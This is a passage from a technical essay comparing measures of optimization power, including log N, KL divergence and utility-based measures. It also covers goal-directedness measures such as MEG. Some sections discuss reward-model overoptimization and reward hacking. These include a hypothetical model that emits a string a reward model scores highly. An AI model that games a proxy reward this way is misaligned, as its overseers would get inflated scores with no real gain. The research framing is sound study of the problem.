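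Replacing the baseline *F* by *F*^*c* divides every power *N* by *c* and so subtracts log *c* from every score log *N*. If there is no reason to prefer one of these baselines, log *N* is only an interval scale, or a difference scale if the unit is fixed as bits. Ratios of *N* stay the same. With *c* = 4, for example, powers of 256 and 16 become 64 and 4, and the first is still 16 times the second.

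Pass-or-fail tasks are a special case, because for any two baselines that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, one's chance of failing is a power of the other's. Suppose one system passes half the time and another passes 90% of the time. Matching them takes 69 and 229 draws if a random draw passes 1% of the time, and 6.6 and 21.9 draws if it passes 10% of the time, so the ratio is about 3.3 with either baseline.

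| Chance that a random draw passes | 50% system, log *N* | 90% system, log *N* | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.11 bits | 7.84 bits | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 2.72 bits | 4.45 bits | 1.73 | 1.64 |

So people who disagree about the baseline still agree about the gap. With the expected ranking measure, the ratio, here 1.8, stays the same, while the gap depends on the baseline.

With three or more levels, two baselines are rarely powers of each other, and changing the baseline can do more than shift the scores. In reinforcement learning, the distribution that the model samples from also changes as it learns. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with best-of-*N*, which always samples from the original model. How often the original model produces the best answers determines how well best-of-*N* works, but reinforcement learning can change how often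 the model being trained produces them.

### Systems that are not best-of-N

Most optimizers don't produce distributions of this form. A system that always reaches X6, the second-best of the eight states, doesn't match any *N*, because best-of-*N* selection always has some chance of reaching X7. Matching a system that always reaches X7 would require an infinite *N*.

Other systems match different values of *N* at different outcome levels. The chess program wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10%. If the baseline player wins 10%, draws 30% and loses 60%, it would need the best of 4.5 tries to lose as rarely as the program, but the best of 8.7 to win as often. The program therefore stochastically dominates the best of 4.5 tries and is dominated by the best of 8.7, so its score lies between 2.17 and 3.12 bits. We can rank two programs if their ranges don't overlap, but we may not be able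 to if they do.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also don't fit the best-of-*N* form. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes findings that such training raises the chance that a single answer is correct, yet the original model does better when both models get many tries. If the trained model were a best-of-*N* version of the original, with *N* at least 1 on every problem, its *k* tries would succeed at least as often as *k* tries of the original, so the original could never overtake it.

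Suppose the original model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while the trained model solves them 90% and 1% of the time. On a single try, the trained model has the higher average, 45.5% against 30%. With 50 tries, the original solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still fails the hard one 60% of the time. Measured in log *N*, training added 1.7 bits on the easy problem and removed 3.4 bits on the hard one.

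The point where the two curves cross varies greatly. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared later training checkpoints with an early one and found that reinforcement learning raised the score at every *N* tested, but by less at larger *N*. Extending the trend in a straight line put the crossing between a million and a hundred million samples, compared with 100 to 1,000 in earlier work on mathematics. Because this crossing is an extrapolation, it is weaker evidence against the best-of-*N* form than an observed crossing.

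### KL divergence

Many researchers measure optimization by *KL divergence*, which applies to any system with a known distribution of outcomes. If the system reaches outcome *y* with probability *q*(*y*), and the baseline reaches it with probability *p*(*y*), the divergence of the system from the baseline is

KL = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

The ratio is how many times more likely an outcome is under the system than under the baseline, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes the system produces. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits. A system that leaves the baseline unchanged has a KL divergence of zero.

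In the eight-state example, a system that always reaches X7 makes that outcome eight times as likely and scores 3 bits on KL divergence, the same as on the ranking measure. A system that always reaches X0, the worst outcome, also scores 3 bits on KL divergence. KL divergence doesn't depend on the ranking, so it measures how much a system changed the outcomes, not whether it improved them.

When a system keeps drawing until it gets something good enough, the KL divergence equals the ranking measure of the worst acceptable outcome. If a random draw is good enough with probability *w*, this process makes every acceptable outcome 1/*w* times as likely, so both measures equal log(1/*w*). OpenAI uses this case to explain the claim that KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done".

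For best-of-*N*, let *u* be the share of the baseline that ranks below the outcome. With continuous outcomes and no ties, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random draw, so its density is 1. For best-of-*N*, the chance of landing at or below *u* is *u*^*N*, and the density is *Nu*^(*N*−1). The divergence is therefore the average of

log *N* + (*N* − 1) log *u*.

To find the average of log *u*, note that −log *u* exceeds a number *s* with probability e^(−*Ns*), so it is exponentially distributed with mean 1/*N*. Substituting −1/*N* for the average of log *u* gives

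KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats.

The expected ranking measure has a similar derivation. An outcome at *u* scores −log(1 − *u*), because a share 1 − *u* of the baseline is at least as good. For a random draw, this score exceeds *s* with probability e^(−*s*). The lifetime of a light bulb has the same distribution if the bulb lasts a year on average and is no more likely to fail when it is old. Best-of-*N* then corresponds to the last of *N* bulbs to burn out. The first failure comes after 1/*N* of a year on average, the next takes another 1/(*N* − 1), and the last bulb burns alone for a further year. So the expected score is

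1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* nats,

which is the *N*th harmonic number. A related argument from exponential distributions appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which uses it to bound the KL divergence.

### Three scores for the same selection

The table gives all three scores in bits for continuous outcomes.

| Selection | log *N* | KL divergence | Expected ranking measure |
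|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Best-of-2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| Best-of-16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| Best-of-256 | 8 | 6.56 | 8.84 |

Going from best-of-16 to best-of-256 adds 4 bits by log *N*, 3.92 by KL divergence and 3.96 by the expected ranking measure. These gaps nearly agree, but the ratios don't, because best-of-256 scores 2, 2.48 and 1.81 times as much as best-of-16. As *N* grows, KL divergence settles 1.44 bits below log *N* and the expected ranking measure settles 0.83 bits above it, and constant differences don't affect interval comparisons. For small *N* even the gaps disagree, since a second draw adds 1, 0.28 or 0.72 bits. Subtracting the 1.44 bits of a random draw from the ranking measure doesn't make the ratios agree either, since its ratio becomes 2.15.

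Other reasonable-looking scores disagree even on the large gaps. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and measuring how far the baseline departs from best-of-*N*, instead of the reverse, gives *N* − 1 − log *N* nats. Best-of-16 then scores 17.6 bits and best-of-256 scores 360.

The formula for KL divergence is also inaccurate when there are few possible outcomes. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 is better, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as *N* increases. In the eight-state example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 2.42 bits and best-of-256 has 3.00, but the formula gives 2.65 and 6.56. The formula is accurate when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice among the *N* draws. This is often true of long answers,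 but not of answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

Outside the best-of-*N* family, the scores can even differ on which system optimizes more. Best-of-16 and drawing until an outcome falls in the top 2/17 of the baseline both beat a fresh random draw 16 times in 17.

| | Best-of-16 | Draw until in the top 2/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws needed | 16 | 8.5 on average |
| KL divergence | 2.65 bits | 3.09 bits |
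| Expected ranking measure | 4.88 bits | 4.53 bits |

The second procedure optimizes more as measured by KL divergence, but best-of-16 optimizes more by the ranking measure. Neither stochastically dominates the other, because best-of-16 falls below the top 2/17 about 13.5% of the time but reaches the very best outcomes more often.

### Spending a KL budget

KL divergence has an advantage over log *N* because it adds over independent tasks. A system that applies best-of-16 separately to ten unrelated tasks has a total divergence of 26.5 bits, but its combined results aren't best-of-*N* for any *N* under a ranking that covers all ten. But KL divergence doesn't add over rounds of selection. Two rounds of best-of-16 give 6.56 bits, which is more than twice the 2.65 bits from one round.

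The two measures are more closely related when the goal is the highest expected reward for a given KL divergence. The Boltzmann optimizer's exponential reweighting, with reward as the value, achieves this, and best-of-*N* does nearly as well. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the two methods become equivalent in the limit under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. In its simulations with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, they were never more than 0.01 apart in KL divergence for *N* up to 1,000. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence also holds when each symbol depends on earlier ones.

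With few outcomes, the distributions can look quite different even though their trade-offs are almost the same. Beirami and colleagues found this for three outcomes with baseline probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

A selection method can do nearly as well as best-of-*N* without having its ratio scale. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes *best-of-Poisson*, which makes one draw plus a random number of extra draws and keeps the best. When rewards are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected reward. But picking the better of two best-of-Poisson winners isn't itself best-of-Poisson, because it always takes at least two draws and best-of-Poisson sometimes makes only one. Selecting among winners therefore doesn't provide an additive score for this family.

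### Experiments with reward models

KL divergence became a common measure of optimization partly through experiments on *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If you optimize too hard against it, the answers' scores keep rising while their quality falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-*N* or reinforcement learning, and scored the results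 with the gold model.

They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-*N*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the methods, but in both curves α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline. For best-of-*N*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-*N* curve using data up to *N* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still fit when they tested it up to *N* = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores declined less.

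Within a single method, the main finding requires only an ordinal scale. If the gold score peaks at a certain *N*, it peaks at the same point whether we plot it against *N*, log *N* or KL divergence. The formula for the curve does depend on which of these we use.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. In best-of-*N*, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to improve the gold score and to reach the point where that score began to decline. They noted that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

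They tried the proxy score as an alternative, since both methods directly optimize it. By that measure the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. OpenAI likewise warns that "not all nats are equal" and reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

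Comparing only how often each system reaches each level of the ranking would remove some of the waste. A model that rewords its answers without changing their quality would then score zero. The score for best-of-*N* would stay the same, because its selection depends only on rank. But a system that always reaches the worst outcome would still score as highly as one that always reaches an equally improbable best outcome.

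### KL divergence since 2022

Researchers have kept using KL divergence, mostly as a budget. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes over-optimization in terms of KL distance, and notes that the usual reinforcement learning methods use much more KL distance than best-of-*N*.

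Beirami and colleagues want the KL divergence to be small, because a model that stays close to the original is more likely to keep its other abilities. On this view, if two methods get the same reward, the one with less KL divergence is better. If KL divergence measured optimization power, the worse method would be the stronger optimizer.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if very high rewards are not rare enough under the baseline, a system can get an arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no KL divergence. For example, if an answer with a reward of a million has a baseline probability of one in a trillion, raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the expected reward but only about 0.00015 nats of KL divergence. The reward models they tested didn't seem to have such a distribution. Scores on the ranking measure can't be distributed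 this way when outcomes are continuous, because each additional bit halves the baseline probability of scoring that high.

Their opposite example is a model that behaves normally 99% of the time and otherwise outputs a string that the reward model scores highly. The string is so improbable that the KL divergence is over 13 nats, yet the expected reward rises by less than 0.03. By the formula for best-of-*N*, 13.35 nats corresponds to about 1.7 million draws, but 99% of the time this model behaves like a single draw from the original model.

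Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* that KL divergence can be very misleading about the number of draws because it is the average of a logarithm, and a few extreme outcomes can dominate an average. They replace it with a *coverage profile*, a curve that gives, for each *N*, the chance that an answer from the target system is at least *N* times as likely under the target as under the baseline. If that chance is small, roughly *N* draws from the baseline are enough to do nearly as well as the target. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage predicted success after many tries better than KL divergence did. During training, KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. But two systems' curves can cross, so we can't always use them to tell which system is further from the baseline.

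In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still describe a KL budget as optimization effort, and ask how large it should be when the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons. In their theoretical model, answers have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and a system with a budget of *K* nats can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2*K*). Limited data impose a similar ceiling, which grows with the square root of log *M*, so any budget beyond roughly log *M* nats is wasted or harmful.

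They tested the data ceiling by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two are nearly indistinguishable. Both fitted far better than *M* or its square root. The results were similar for best-of-*N* and exponential reweighting, so at least this pattern doesn't depend on which of the two methods is used.

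The theoretical limit on the gain in reward is 2σ at 2 nats of KL divergence and 4σ at 8 nats. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the KL divergence, so "twice as much optimization" is a different amount depending on whether we measure it in nats or in reward.

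## What changes when the measure uses utilities instead of rankings?

A utility function is derived from choices between gambles, whereas rewards are chosen by engineers. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about a person's preferences between gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. It requires four things of them:

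1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

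If preferences meet these conditions, we can give each outcome a number *u* so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected *u*. The theorem also shows that any other numbers that do this have the form α*u* + β, with α positive.

Once the best and worst outcomes have utilities, every other utility is fixed, just as two fixed points determine a thermometer's scale. Those two utilities can be any numbers, as long as the best outcome gets the higher one. For any other outcome *x*, continuity implies that there is a probability *t* at which the person is indifferent between *x* and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *t* and the worst otherwise. The utility of *x* must then equal *t* times the utility of the best outcome plus (1 − *t*) times the utility of the worst.

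In the earlier example with water, coffee and tea, setting water at 0 and tea at 1 puts coffee at 0.5. Squaring these numbers gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps the ranking but wrongly makes the coin toss between tea and water better than coffee. So utility is an interval scale.

### Gains for one agent and for two

The natural utility-based measure is the *gain*, the expected utility a system brings about minus the expected utility of the baseline. Replacing *u* with α*u* + β multiplies the gain by α, and β cancels, so a single agent's gains are on a ratio scale.

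In the eight-state example with utilities 0 to 7, the baseline averages 3.5. Always reaching X6 gains 2.5, and always reaching X4 gains 0.5, a fifth as much. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 100, the gains become 25 and 5, and their ratio is still 5. But the ratio depends on the baseline. If the baseline averaged 3, the gains would be 3 and 1. The difference between the two systems would still be 2, so without a fixed baseline the measure is again on an interval scale.

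Two agents with different utility functions have no common unit. Suppose Ann and Ben each get an assistant.

| | Expected utility before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Ben, with his utilities multiplied by 10 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Both rows for Ben describe the same preferences and would lead him to the same choices, so it is meaningless to say that Ann's assistant achieved three times as much as Ben's, or even that it achieved more. We can still compare the ratio of one person's gains with the ratio of another's. If Ann's previous assistant had gained her 1 and Ben's had gained him 0.5 (in his first set of numbers), then Ann's gain has tripled and Ben's has doubled, whatever units we choose.

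Comparing the utilities of two systems that each pursue their own goal raises what economists call the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. The problem doesn't arise when we judge both systems by the same utility function, such as that of a user choosing between them.

One remedy is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. This gives definite numbers, but it assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead scores how well a person can attain each possible goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that this avoids the non-uniqueness of utility functions. The zero and the unit are no longer arbitrary, but someone still has to decide that a 10-point better chance of getting a taco counts the same as a 10-point better chance of recovering from an illness.

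*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) measures the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress toward its goal. The resource can be measured in the same unit for two agents, such as joules, but progress has meaning only relative to a goal.

### Altair's growth rate

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair (2012) notes that the ranking measure ignores how much better the missed outcomes were. Two systems may reach equally good outcomes and have the same baseline chance of doing better, even if one missed something far better and the other only something slightly better. He therefore looked at how fast expected utility changes. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because optimizers can improve themselves.

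The rate of change of expected utility alone fails the growth requirement, since a constant rate produces only steady growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives a percentage growth rate, but it also gives a positive score when expected utility is negative and falling. Altair tentatively settled on dividing by the absolute value instead, though he disliked how ad hoc this looked.

A percentage change in utility is meaningful only if utility has a real zero. If expected utility rises from 100 to 110, it has grown by 10%. If we add 900 to every utility, the same change is from 1,000 to 1,010, or 1%. Altair noticed this and suggested that utility may have a natural zero, the point at which a system has no resources and so can't do anything. He also thought nobody would put stubbing a toe at 1,000,000 and getting a car at 1,002,000. People may well find some zeros more natural than others,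 but their choices between gambles are the same wherever we put the zero, so the argument for a natural zero needs evidence from outside the theorem.

A commenter rejected the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that growth should be exponential only if optimization power itself keeps increasing, and that the plain rate of change is good enough. Using that rate makes the measure a ratio scale for one agent, without needing a natural zero.

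The commenters also worked out a measure that has no unit. It is the expected utility of what the agent does, minus the average utility of all its options, divided by the standard deviation of those utilities. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change the score, but changing the list of options can. If one option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, choosing it scores 3 when there are 10 options and 10 when there are 101. The same choices are worth 3.3 and 6.7 bits, so the score more than triples when the bits double. Altair objected that some optimizers, such as forest fires, have no clear list of outputs, and that random outputs can be very destructive. For example, a car with random controls does far more damage than one that is standing still.

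### Wentworth's description lengths

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) shows how to turn any utility function into bits. Wentworth constructs a probability model in which the states an agent wants are the probable ones. An efficient code gives probable things shorter descriptions than improbable ones, just as Morse code gives "e" a shorter signal than "q". If the agent wants a house, a world with a finished house has a shorter description than a world with a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

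With finitely many outcomes, the model gives outcome *x* the probability 2^(α*u*(*x*))/*Z*, where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Describing *x* then takes

log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits.

Each unit of utility shortens the description by α bits, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes expected description length.

The measure depends on an arbitrary scale factor, α. For utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with α = 1, the descriptions take 3.91, 2.91, 1.91 and 0.91 bits, so the best outcome's description is 3 bits shorter than the worst's. With α = 2, they take 6.41, 4.41, 2.41 and 0.41 bits, and the difference is 6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra utility, so rescaling utility rescales the bits.

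If there are infinitely many outcomes, description lengths can become infinite. For example, if an agent values every additional paperclip equally, its model would have to give ever higher probabilities to ever larger numbers of paperclips, and these can't sum to 1. Wentworth handles this by capping the number of paperclips and then raising the cap. As the cap rises, every description length grows without limit, but the difference between two lengths can stay finite, at 2 bits for example.

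A commenter raised the question of size with the example of someone who dislikes a random quarter of a world's 2¹⁰⁰ states and likes the rest equally. Specifying a liked state takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this person narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, no matter how much they care. Wentworth considered this an advantage, since the person really is easy to satisfy, and added that a change in utility is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function. The commenter replied that even these relative differences can be enormous. If some liked states are worth 1 and others 2, it matters a great deal whether the disliked ones are worth 0 or −10¹⁰⁰.

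Both are right about utility, but the 0.42 bits come from counting states, as in the ranking measure. In Wentworth's model, moving this person from a disliked state to a liked one saves α bits, where α can be any positive number.

### Measuring from the worst outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures every utility from the worst outcome to try to avoid both arbitrary choices. It then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converts that share into bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the share.

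The formula always gives the second-best of three outcomes 0 bits, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total and the other two account for all of it. Reaching the second-best outcome was meant to count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The formula also gives a very valuable outcome a low score. In the eight-state example, X7 accounts for a quarter of the total and scores 2 bits, but if its utility were ten trillion, it would account for nearly all of the total and score almost 0 bits.

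MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote the post, gave up the formula for a different reason. They say that an imaginary outcome with zero probability and very low utility can make the score arbitrarily small. Such an outcome actually pushes the score toward that of the ranking measure. For example, adding one worth −1,000 raises X7's score from 2 bits to 2.99. They are still right that the measure is fragile, because an outcome that never happens shouldn't affect the score.

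### Six conditions and what they leave

In the sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, they start from conditions instead of a formula. The measure takes a baseline distribution *p*, the distribution *q* that the system brings about, and a utility function *u*. They ask for:

1. Continuity: small changes in *p*, *q* or *u* don't make the score jump.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
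3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it either.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: the score is zero if *q* and *p* have the same expected utility.
5. Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility gives a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: the score of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their scores.

Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of the scores of its individual outcomes, just as entropy is the average of surprisals.

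The ranking measure satisfies the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the 3 for certain is better than an even chance of 0 or 4, which averages 2. Yet the ranking measure gives the gamble a higher score, 0.79 bits compared with 0.58 for the certain outcome.

Their Proposition 1 states that a measure satisfies all six conditions exactly when it is the expected value of one chosen representative of the utility function, with its zero at the baseline's expected utility. Writing E for expected value, this is

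OP(*p*, *q*, *u*) = (E_*q*(*u*) − E_*p*(*u*))/*s*(*p*, *u*),

where *s* is a positive unit that grows in proportion when we rescale *u*. It is the same gain as before, together with a rule for choosing the unit.

In the proof, convex-linearity implies that the score is the average under *q* of some number *f*(*x*) for each outcome. Strict monotonicity implies that averages of *f* rank distributions in the same order as averages of *u*. So *f* is a utility function for the same preferences, and by the uniqueness theorem it must equal α*u* + β. The score must be zero when *q* is the baseline, which fixes β and makes the score equal to α times the gain. The invariance conditions then require α to halve when the utilities double, and continuity rules out jumps in α.

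We have to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because the conditions contradict each other for them. If we shrink an agent's utilities toward a constant, scaling invariance keeps a positive score unchanged, but the score must be zero once the utilities are constant, so it jumps.

Many choices of unit remain. *Optimisation Measures* uses the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, which works only for agents that prefer the first. The difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes also works for agents that don't. With that unit, always reaching X6 in the eight-state example scores 2.5/7, or 0.36. But adding an imaginary outcome worth −1,000 stretches the range to 1,007 and lowers the score to 0.0025, so the worry about imaginary outcomes is justified here.

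MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present the result as an impossibility because they also want the measure to be "interesting", meaning that it doesn't just repeat expected utility. This requirement is informal, and they admit that a subtler unit might satisfy it. The proposition itself shows that, for a fixed baseline and utility function, every measure that meets the six conditions is proportional to the gain, and that comparing two agents depends on a unit that the conditions don't specify. It therefore doesn't rule out measuring optimization with utilities. Altair's growth rate, adapted to this setting, divides the gain by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility and meets every condition except translation invariance.

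Someone who doesn't accept the conditions can avoid the conclusion. A commenter imagines wanting as much income as possible and choosing between a menial job and a robbery that goes unpunished but pays less. The commenter asks why the robbery should require less optimization power. The reply is that difficulty is a reasonable thing to measure, but we may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

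### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping convex-linearity and treating KL divergence from the baseline as a measure of disturbance. A system's score is the least disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the system's. A system that makes large but pointless changes gets no credit for them. Only the order of distributions by expected utility matters, so the score, in bits, doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of utility.

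If heads on a fair coin is worth 1 and tails is worth 0, the baseline's expected utility is 0.5. To raise it to 0.9, a system has to make heads come up 90% of the time. The KL divergence of that distribution from a fair coin is 0.53 bits. Guaranteeing heads gives a divergence of 1 bit, the same as on the ranking measure.

Convex-linearity fails. Suppose the system acts only half the time and otherwise leaves the coin alone. Heads then comes up 70% of the time, and the measure gives 0.12 bits instead of half of 0.53.

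If we add a second fair coin that the system never touches and let total utility be the number of heads, the baseline's expected utility is 1 and the system raises it to 1.4. Making each coin come up heads 70% of the time would also give 1.4, at 0.12 bits per coin. The score therefore falls from 0.53 bits to 0.24, even though the system did the same thing to the first coin. With nine untouched coins, it falls to 0.05. Spreading the same increase over more coins takes fewer bits because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probability.

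The bits add if the system treats both coins alike. Raising both to 90% takes 1.06 bits, twice as many as raising one. But two agents that perform the same act can get very different scores if one also cares about things it doesn't affect. Removing the unit of utility therefore doesn't make agents with different goals fully comparable.

*Optimisation Measures* reverses the KL divergence, measuring how far the baseline departs from the new distribution. Raising the probability of heads to 90% then measures as 0.74 bits, and guaranteeing heads gives an infinite value. The example with one untouched coin gives 0.24 bits in both directions.

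The post also extends the measure to losses. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to bring it back to at least the baseline level. Raising the probability of heads to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and lowering it to 10% scores −0.53. This rule is meant for accidental damage. For deliberate harm, the post suggests using minus the least disturbance needed to do at least as badly, which changes the score for lowering heads to 10% to −0.74.

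### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on an agent's actions instead of its results. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict those actions if we assume the agent is pursuing a given utility function than if we assume it acts at random.

The calculation first finds the most random way of acting that attains each level of expected utility the agent could reach. It then uses whichever of these best predicts what the agent actually does. The result is the average logarithm of the probability that this way of acting gives to the agent's actions, minus the same average under uniformly random choice, summed over all the agent's decisions. Including every level of expected utility allows for agents that pursue a goal incompetently.

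In the MEG paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits (0.19 nats), and one that always does scores 1 bit (0.69 nats). For a single decision like this, MEG equals Garrabrant's least disturbance if actions replace outcomes, the baseline is random action, and the KL divergence is taken from that baseline.

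MEG doesn't change when we shift or rescale the utilities. If it plugged the utilities directly into a fixed exponential formula for predicting actions, as in Wentworth's model with α = 1, doubling them would make the mouse look more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing whichever α best fits the behaviour, so α halves when the utilities double. They also prove that an agent can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect.

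Zero corresponds to random action. The maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, and an agent reaches it by always taking a uniquely best action. The maximum therefore depends on how we describe the choice. If the mouse could also stay put, it would have three options instead of two, and the maximum would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

Ratios have a fairly concrete meaning here, because MEG is the average amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. An observer needs about 10 bits to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1. That takes about 10 trials with the mouse that always finds the cheese, and about 36 with the one that finds it 80% of the time. The evidence doesn't add over different decisions, though. If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time in one task and at random in another, the two tasks together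 score 0.13 bits because, as with the untouched coin, a single value of α has to account for both.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since the same utility function predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, but mention that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than random.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a small simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. An agent that took a random action 10% of the time scored 2.4 nats, and one that did so 50% of the time scored 0.20. Another test made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the best policy each time. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9 with four squares. The overall drop is what one would expect if success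 at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

When the researchers didn't specify the goal and searched for the utility function that fits best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies still headed for the nearest goal squares, so they seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal with determination. How goal-directed an agent is thus depends on which goal we have in mind. If we allow any utility function over the agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs is uninformative.

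### Successors to MEG

A low MEG score can mean that an agent isn't trying or that it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by dividing the agent's gain over random action by the gain it would make if it used its abilities fully. The zero and unit of the reward cancel, so 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of the agent's abilities. This ratio has the form that Proposition 1 describes, with a unit that depends on the agent.

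In one task, a language model measures blocks with a noisy instrument and builds the tallest two-block tower it can. Suppose a random tower averages 15 cm. A model that measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one scores 0.5. A model that measures only well enough to build a 16 cm tower scores 1 for reaching the same height. Switching to inches wouldn't change these scores, but they show what share of its ability a model uses, not how much it achieves.

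Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's skill from separate subtasks, such as reporting the height of a single block. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a confounder, and supplements behavioural tests by checking whether information about the goal can be read from a model's internal activations.

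*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) compares reward functions instead. It standardizes them to remove differences that don't affect the best behaviour, then measures how far a system's reward function is from a perfect agent's. It allows two common distance formulas, which can rank systems in different orders. If one system differs from the perfect agent by 3 and 4 in two places and another differs by 6 in one place, adding the differences gives distances of 7 and 6, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 5 and 6.

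## Can results on many tasks place systems on an interval scale?

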